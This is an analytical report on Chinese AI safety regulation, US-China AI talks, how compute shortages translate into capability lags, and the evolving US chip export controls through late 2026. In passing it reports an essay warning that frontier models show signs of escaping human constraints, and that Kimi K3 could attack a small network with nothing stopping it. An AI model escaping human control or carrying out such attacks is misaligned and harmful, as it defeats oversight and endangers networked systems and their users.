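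A technical standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to get forbidden answers from the model. Other standards require labels on AI-generated text, images and sound. In 2026 the government also finalized rules on AI companions. These ban virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

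Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that Chinese regulators have so far treated AI safety mainly as a matter of regime security. Their rules restrict what a model may tell the public about Taiwan or the Tiananmen killings, but do not require developers to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, or to withhold one that could.

Developers seem to respond to what the authorities check. In a test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot may have followed the rule where it expected the authorities to enforce it and put less effort in elsewhere. If so, the safeguards against catastrophic misuse may be weak more because no one enforces a requirement for them than because developers can't build them.

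### Signs of a change in Beijing

Chinese officials have begun to address the larger dangers, mostly in documents without legal force. In September 2025 China's main AI standards body issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies are free not to follow. In an article published by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it kept the Communist Party's focus on information content and added risks such as CBRN misuse and the spread of open-weight models. They treat the framework as a guide to how Chinese experts think and a possible preview of later standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

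Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and works with Chinese laboratories on safety, so it has good access but also some reason to report favorably. That month it also reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of AI-assisted biology.

Lawmakers have been more cautious when they have acted. In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. AI Safety in China explains that the article commits the government to support research, supply data and computing power, and improve risk monitoring. Because the article is in a chapter about what the state will do, it adds few requirements for developers. AI Safety in China also reported that, around the same time, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that humans could lose control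 of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

State-backed testers have been more active. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China. It had tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models but CAICT withholds most of the models' names. Buyers and foreign governments therefore cannot use such results to tell which developers are careful.

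The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes more. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examined frontier models in seven risk areas, using "yellow lines" as early warnings. It found that no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models had already crossed the line, and it judged many models' safeguards inadequate. This is the kind of evaluation that Anthropic found missing among Chinese companies, but it does not replace developers' testing of their own models before release.

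Chinese companies have also made their own safety commitments, though AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was notably absent from the second round of them. By autumn 2026, Concordia AI had reported a staged release for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offense at Kimi. Concordia also argued that the AI export controls China introduced that autumn would not end open-weight releases.

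In November the government signaled that binding law might follow. China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported on 3 November. Later that month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not binding and the announcement leaves open what the law will require, but they make it harder to claim that Beijing does not take the danger seriously.

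### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China has joined international statements about AI risk. China and the United States were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023, according to the state newspaper China Daily. The signatories recognized potentially catastrophic risks and promised to cooperate on research, but the declaration did not require tests. The Chinese and US governments held direct talks on AI in May 2024, and later that year their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the talks then stopped for two years.

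US-China talks on AI resumed after Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyberattacks. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits Mythos with putting safety back on the agenda. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who named the planned AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements.

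At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports that Trump said afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said he did not want to open American AI to China while America was so far ahead.

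The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's report was more general, quoting Xi as urging both countries to keep AI under human control. The American account comes from a television interview, so it isn't clear how firmly either government has committed itself.

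The incident channel might help the two countries avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and human control of weapons would matter a great deal in a war. Neither agreement requires a developer to test a model or delay its release. The agreements weaken the claim that Beijing will not talk about AI risk, but they do not amount to adopting the standards in premise 2.

The US position is at least as much of an obstacle to a shared standard as China's. At the UN Security Council in 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But he told Fox News the same week that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Guo Shan, an economist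 at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of safety talks.

### Whether authoritarian government explains the difference

The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for nine AI companies fit poorly with the view, common among advocates of chip restrictions, that China's record on AI safety is to be expected from an authoritarian state. If the type of government were the main cause, companies under the same government should behave alike, and those in democracies should do better. But DeepSeek trails Alibaba and Z.ai, which are also Chinese, and an American and a French company rank near the bottom. Nine companies are too few to settle the question, though they do show that being based in a democracy doesn't guarantee that a developer is careful.

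The fact that Chinese developers are behind may explain more. A developer whose models trail the frontier has less reason to fear them, and usually less money for testing. It can also win users by giving its models' weights away, as Mistral has done in France. The three companies with the best grades are among those with the most capable models. If this explanation is right, Chinese developers should become more careful as their models become more dangerous. GLM-5.2's improved refusals and the staged release of its successor are consistent with this, but K3 could attack a small network and had no safeguards that stopped it from trying.

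Authoritarian government better explains why China's binding rules put protecting the Party ahead of preventing a pandemic. It also makes Chinese practice harder to check, because a state tester can withhold the names of risky models and no newspaper or opposition politician can press for them. American companies also disclose too little, but they face lawsuits, hostile legislators and reporters who read their safety documents closely.

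The same government could also impose a safety standard quickly if it chose to. Chinese developers already register their models and filter their training data because the state requires it. Requiring them to test for biological and cyber risks before publishing weights would be less demanding in some respects than the censorship rules, though it might end their open-weight releases. This is why Amodei's one exception to premise 2, an agreement against biological weapons, looks plausible.

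If K3's open-weight successor can attack a hospital, the danger is the same whether its developer was careless, short of money or following orders. No Chinese law currently requires the developer to test for that ability or withhold the model, so premise 2 is correct to that extent. The stronger claim, that China would refuse a standard if others agreed on one, is untested because the United States has not offered to be bound by one either.

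## How computing power limits AI development

Premise 3 is that computing power limits what a state can build. Few people doubt that training a large model takes many chips, but they disagree about how far a developer with fewer chips falls behind. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation, and a developer short of chips can also find or copy these methods.

### What developers use their chips for

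A developer divides its chips among experiments, the final training run and serving users. Experiments usually take the most. Researchers train small models to test an idea, train larger ones to see whether it still works, and have existing models write practice material for new ones. The final run produces the model that customers know by name. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, drew on new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They write for Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the growth of AI and sells advisory services.

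A developer with too few chips for experiments tries fewer ideas, or tries them only on small models, where the results can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes one of the researchers behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 describing many improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer with too few chips for the final training run must train a smaller model, use less data or let the run take longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

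When a developer has too little computing power to serve its users, they face usage limits, slow replies or high prices. Even well-supplied developers run short. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026 and still could not meet customer demand. At most 27% of that computing power served paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Better software can partly make up for a shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

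The same chips can do all three jobs, so a developer can protect one by cutting another. A Chinese developer that wants a frontier model can put nearly all its chips into research and serve few customers. Publishing the weights makes this easier, since whoever downloads the model supplies the chips to run it. Chip restrictions could therefore shrink Chinese developers' own services well before they affect the best Chinese model. They might also encourage the open-weight releases that worry supporters of the restrictions.

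### How more computing power makes a better model

If a developer multiplies the computing power it uses for training by some factor, the model's ability rises by a roughly fixed amount. Going from 10 units to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10. As a formula:

ability = a + b × ln(E × C)

C is the number of calculations in the training run. E is the efficiency of the developer's methods and data compared with a reference year, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to test scores. Epoch calls the product E × C effective compute.

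Algorithmic progress is a rise in E. If a new method doubles E, a developer can reach the same ability with half the calculations, or get a better model with the same number. Epoch prefers to call this software progress, because much of the gain seems to come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

Estimates of how fast E rises differ widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that it grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3 from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that figure with an older Epoch estimate and Amodei's guess of about 4, and notes that the three agree closely. Epoch AI has since raised its best guess to about 10, with an 80% chance that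 the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly computing power requirements fall for a level of ability that has already been achieved. That is close to the situation of a developer trying to catch up, but the method fits trend lines to only a handful of models at each level.

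### From a shortage to a lag

Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, and a follower uses the same methods with k times less computing power. The follower then has as much effective compute as the frontier had L years earlier, where g^L = k. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

L = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of only 1.49 a year since 2023. Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, as Epoch AI found for AI models since 2010, and a developer that cannot legally buy advanced chips has trouble matching that growth.

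If methods did not improve, g would be 5, and a developer with a tenth of the computing power would be ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years behind, or about 17 months. Methods do improve, so g is the product of the growth rates of computing power and software. The table uses software progress of 3 times a year, on which several estimates agree, and 10 times a year, which is Epoch's newer guess. The last two columns rearrange the formula (k = g^L) to find how severe a shortage would produce the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for.

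| Yearly growth at the frontier | g | Lag from a tenfold shortage | Shortage needed for 12 months | Shortage needed for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute only (5×) | 5 | 17 months | 5× | 25× |
| With software progress of 3× | 15 | 10 months | 15× | 225× |
| With software progress of 10× | 50 | 7 months | 50× | 2,500× |

The lag gets shorter as methods improve faster, although the follower's models are no closer to the frontier in ability. In every row the follower has a tenth of the frontier's effective compute, and a faster frontier needed less time to make that tenfold gain. This is a problem for supporters of the restrictions, because if followers get new methods as soon as leaders do, a tenfold shortage probably delays them by less than a year.

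Developers behind the leaders often get software improvements later. If software efficiency triples each year, a developer whose methods are six months out of date loses a further factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3). A tenfold shortage of computing power then has the same effect as a seventeenfold one, and the developer's lag rises from 10 months to nearly 13.

### Where the formula misleads

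Training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown by using their rising revenue and funding to obtain more. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and on current trends they will reach the nine-month limit around 2027. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5 times a year while methods still improved threefold each year, a tenfold shortage of compute would mean a lag of about 14 months instead of 10.

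The size of the shortage can also change. If the leader's computing power grows fivefold each year and the follower's only fourfold, a tenfold shortage becomes nearly twentyfold in three years, and the 10-month lag becomes 13. A fixed legal limit on chip performance tends to widen the shortage because the best chips keep improving. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the performance of Nvidia's chips in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubles every 1.43 years. It put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and calculated that a change in the rules could shrink it to 3.54 times. Neither number is a value of k, since a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity.

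Training compute is an unreliable guide to the capability of any single model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes one exception to the trend, in which OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. Compute accounts for the trend over several years better than for the gap between two particular releases.

The formula also assumes that a new method helps everyone equally. In experiments described by Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16. If other improvements behave this way, the developer with more chips gains more from the same published idea, and the formula understates the lag. But modern training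 runs are many millions of times larger, and Epoch is cautious about extrapolating the result to that scale.

### Inventing or copying better methods

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need methods ten times as efficient to make up the difference. Its methods would have to be 25 months ahead of the leader's if software efficiency triples each year, or 12 months ahead if it grows tenfold each year.

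Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the computing power can achieve anything similar. It starts by noting that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than MiniMax and Z.ai combined. MiniMax and Z.ai are startups, so the ratio may not hold for larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba.

The first route is to invent better methods. Epoch thinks developers with more chips are more likely to innovate faster, because testing ideas takes chips and rich developers can also pay for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) all came from Google or OpenAI. This history is suggestive, but it doesn't show that those inventions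 required so many chips. Developers with few chips also have reason to try unusual ideas that might save a lot of computation, while rich ones may stick to proven methods because their failed runs cost more.

Copying an AI advance is easier than making it first. Within seven months of Google DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival from limited public information. The rival scored about 80 on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and used roughly half the computing power. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed with their own within months, some of them using several times less computing power for training.

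Epoch still doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. Even a developer that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could just copy what works. Ideas and researchers also move in both directions, so American developers can copy Chinese developers' ideas.

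This last point matters most for premise 3. Copying can keep a follower from falling further behind in methods, but it cannot put it ahead, and a follower with equally good methods still has the lag shown in the table. Distillation, which Epoch considers the more promising route, could shorten that lag.

Epoch concludes that developers with a tenth of their rivals' computing power probably cannot compete at the frontier. It admits that the evidence is limited and does not rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It also considers the American lead in computing power less certain beyond the next two or three years.

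### Whether scarcity makes developers efficient

A chip shortage might push a developer to find better methods, and DeepSeek is the usual example. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* identifies three techniques behind DeepSeek's V3 model.

- Multi-head latent attention compresses the notes a model keeps on the text it has already read, so each conversation takes up less of a chip's memory.
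- A mixture of experts divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. DeepSeek improved on earlier versions of this design.
- Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict several coming fragments instead of one, so it learns more from the same text.

DeepSeek developed a method called GRPO to train models to reason. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. GRPO uses less computing power than other common methods, which need a second large model to judge how well the first is doing.

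Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, took 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times higher. R1 came out only four months after the first version of o1. Even if software progress cut the computation needed by a factor of 10 each year, four months of progress would cut it by a factor of only about 2. If the o1 estimate is right, DeepSeek beat the trend by a wide margin, as one would expect if scarce computing power pushes developers to be more efficient. However, some of the reduction may have come from distillation, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

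Even a large saving refutes premise 3 only if DeepSeek can keep it to itself. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers, who have far more chips, could use them too. If both sides become ten times as efficient, k doesn't change. American developers also have their own reasons to improve efficiency. Anthropic, which has more potential customers than it can serve, told investors that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through better efficiency.

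Gains in software efficiency also weaken the restrictions by reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If efficiency triples each year, the requirement falls to a twenty-seventh in three years. If it grows tenfold each year, the requirement falls to a thousandth in the same period. Unless progress in methods stops, the restrictions can therefore only delay the point at which a non-adopter with a fixed stock of chips reaches an ability that the adopters consider too dangerous to release.

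### When AI does the research

AI agents now help find better methods, and they run on the same chips as the rest of AI development. A developer with more chips can run more agents, which could widen its lead. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. By the company's own measure, Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in January.

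METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying AI's effect on the pace of AI development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. In April, Epoch had described such gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing.

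Computing power may still explain much of the acceleration, because testing agents' ideas requires it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by people and AI, and compute is the computing power the developer uses for research. He argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research computing as its agents improved, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

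In Tadepalli's model, a developer with as much labor as the leader but a tenth of the research computing makes software progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. If a shortage of chips for its agents also cuts its labor to a tenth of the leader's, its speed falls to 10%. The exponents are assumptions, and the model leaves out copying, which can change the result completely.

Suppose AI doubles the speed of the leader's software progress, so that efficiency rises ninefold a year instead of threefold, while training compute grows fivefold a year on both sides. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute starts 10 months behind. After two years, it is about 14 months behind if it cannot copy the new methods and continues at threefold, but only 7 months behind if it copies everything immediately.

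Several things could keep the leader from widening its lead. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a July 2026 report which argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be hard to put to use, because someone has to divide up their work and recombine the results. If so, extra chips would add less and less to the leader's progress.

Copying may be getting harder. Anthropic has not released the internal models behind its AI R&D acceleration, so rivals cannot study their answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make METR's findings harder to check. They also suggest that Anthropic thinks its rivals could do a good deal more with their existing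 chips if they knew its methods, although it argues that chips are China's main constraint.

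## What the United States chip restrictions prohibit

Premise 4 is that the restrictions reduce the computing power that non-adopters get. Whether this is true depends first on what the restrictions forbid, which has changed almost every year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, writes the restrictions. Chipmakers and their customers kept finding lawful ways around the rules, and BIS kept writing new ones to stop them. The government also loosened the rules more than once.

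### Speed, links and density

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. The second condition reflected how developers train large models, across thousands of chips that constantly share results. Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing only the data exchange. It made the H800 for China, with slower data exchange than the H100, its leading chip at the time, but the same arithmetic speed. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, and Del Sozzo and colleagues credit it with software techniques that made up for the slower data exchange.

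BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test of link speed in October 2023 with a stricter test of calculating power, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = calculations per second, in trillions × bit length of each calculation

An H100 performs up to 989.5 trillion calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It can do twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Exporting a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China requires a licence.

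A limit on TPP alone would have left another gap, because a manufacturer could have sold one powerful chip as several small ones. BIS therefore also set limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 can need a licence if their performance density is high enough.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which is about the same size as the H100 but has a TPP of about 2,370, less than a sixth of the H100's. The limits did not cover memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100. Its low TPP makes it poor for training, but its memory makes it good for running models that are already trained.

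In the 2023 rule, BIS also required a licence for chips sold "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went. A Chinese company could otherwise have ordered them through a subsidiary in Singapore. The same requirement applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

### Chipmaking machines and memory

If China could make equivalent chips, limits on sales would achieve little. The October 2022 rule therefore also restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment, but Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines. The Dutch government had refused since 2019 to let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for the more advanced of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, and Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds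 of chipmaking equipment.

The United States can also claim authority over goods made abroad. Under a foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item needs an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it. This is how US rules cover Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Export Controls* describes two more such rules, which BIS introduced in December 2024, when it also added 140 names to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. BIS exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. This avoided an open dispute with two allies but left the details of some controls to the Dutch and Japanese governments.

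In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and China struggles to make in quantity. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that sellers can generally still export the second generation, HBM2, but need a licence for HBM2e and anything newer. The limits do not apply to memory packaged with a chip that the seller may export. A Chinese customer could therefore get the newer memory as part of an H20, even though Huawei could not buy it for its own chips.

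In August 2025 BIS ended an exemption that had let a few foreign companies with factories in China import American equipment without individual licences. According to its *News and Updates* (2026), BIS would license what these companies needed to keep existing factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them. In February 2026 BIS fined the American company Applied Materials about $252 million, the most the law allowed. The company had sent machines worth $126 million to South Korea for assembly and then on to a blacklisted Chinese buyer without a licence.

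Chinese companies could also get advanced chips by designing them and ordering them from a foreign factory, while describing them as less powerful chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that factories must make. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for example because BIS trusts the designer.

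### A worldwide limit that never took effect

By early 2025, the remaining worry was that chips sold to other countries would benefit China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published that January, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could have bought freely, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Britain. Most other countries would have faced a national cap. Small buyers could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

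In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older controls on China stayed in place. BIS instead warned that training a model for a Chinese company could be a sign of a forbidden military use, and that anyone using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking US law. But a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia for ordinary commercial work with little fear of punishment.

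### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales of a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from the sales.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless there was a strong reason to approve them. They now judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is just under the TPP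 limit.

The seller has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States in January 2026, which rules out new designs made for China.
- Sales must not delay American orders, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use at home.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
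- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The testing condition means that chips made in Taiwan enter the United States before going to China. They then incur a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

The H200 has the same TPP as the H800, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that allowing it returned the performance gap to what it would have been under the 2022 rule. The new policy is looser than the 2022 rule in one respect, because the H200 has the fast links that the H800 lacked.

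### What a seller may send to China now

The table shows the rules as of 5 December 2026 for a buyer in China that is not blacklisted and has no military purpose.

| Product | US position |
|---|---|
| Chips below the 2023 limits, such as Nvidia's L20 | No licence needed under the chip rules |
| H20 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200, MI325X and weaker chips that meet the January 2026 conditions | Licence needed, judged case by case |
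| Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| HBM2e or newer memory, sold separately | Licence needed |

If the same buyer wants H200s for a data centre outside China, the presumption of denial still applies. A company such as Alibaba could therefore get permission to install H200s in Shanghai and be refused them in Singapore.

A licence doesn't guarantee a sale either. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to help its own chipmakers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The sales remain lawful, so Nvidia could ask to resume them.

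### Rented chips

A Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without taking possession of a chip or bringing one into China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of the detailed accounts come from law firms that advise chip sellers and data centres, and complicated rules bring these firms business.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), added up across all the chips those companies can use. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit allows access to at most 757 of them. National Law Review (2026) calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough to exceed it. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion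 Rule would have let a small buyer import each year.

Because data centres might divide a large order among several buildings, BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single pool, even if their only connection is digital. The rules also cover chips already installed. A data centre that starts renting more than the limit to Chinese customers has made what BIS calls a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this also applies to foreign data centres run by American companies.

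Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. VOA reports that BIS confirmed the deadline is 17 February 2027 and will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not automatically end the existing contracts.

### What a developer can do with 757 chips

At full speed, 757 H100s can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 calculations per second. At 40% of that speed, which is plausible for a large training run, they would complete 2.6 × 10^22 calculations a day. The table applies this rate to Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train two earlier models, and to the amount of training computation at which the Diffusion Rule would have restricted a model's weights.

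| Training run | Calculations | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's o1, R1's American predecessor | 4 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| Diffusion Rule limit for model weights | 10^26 | 10½ years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half. Even then, a developer limited to 757 chips could reproduce a strong result from early 2025 but could not train a 2026 frontier model within nine months, which Epoch considers the longest sensible training run.

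It could also adapt an existing open-weight model to new tasks, test ideas on small models, or serve customers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Three servers with eight H100s each could hold one copy, so 757 chips could run about 31 copies, each answering many users at once.

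The limit also applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each Chinese company. A developer could apparently rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres without triggering the limit. The developer could not combine the chips for one large training run, since that would link the data centres, but it could divide its experiments among them. This is a considerable gap, because experiments usually use more computing power than the final training run.

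A second provision narrows the gap, because BIS now reads the 2023 rule's phrase "for an entity" to include any Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A supplier therefore cannot equip a small data centre mainly for one Chinese customer, even with fewer than 757 chips. The ten data centres in the example would each need other customers for at least half their capacity.

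### Knowing the customer's customer

The rule depends on what suppliers know, and a supplier might prefer not to ask. US export law already treats a supplier as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS now also expects a supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide these, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

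Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplies a model to one. This closes an obvious way around the rule through a middleman. But a chip seller in California may have trouble finding out what its customer's customer in Jakarta does with rented computing power, and BIS would have to rely on records that the data centre supplies.

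BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, where all but preapproved buyers need a licence. The UAE government and certain companies were approved in July 2026.

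A data centre may also rent Chinese companies any amount of computing power for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as a shopping site's recommendations, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The same chips could train a language model, so this exemption depends on the user keeping to the declared purpose. The new rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. National Law Review notes that the rule's text therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips there.

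The rule also tightened the checks on foreign chip factories. Holland & Knight warn that chip designers from Israel and other countries now need individual approval from BIS before a factory can ship some of their chips.

### Whether BIS had the authority

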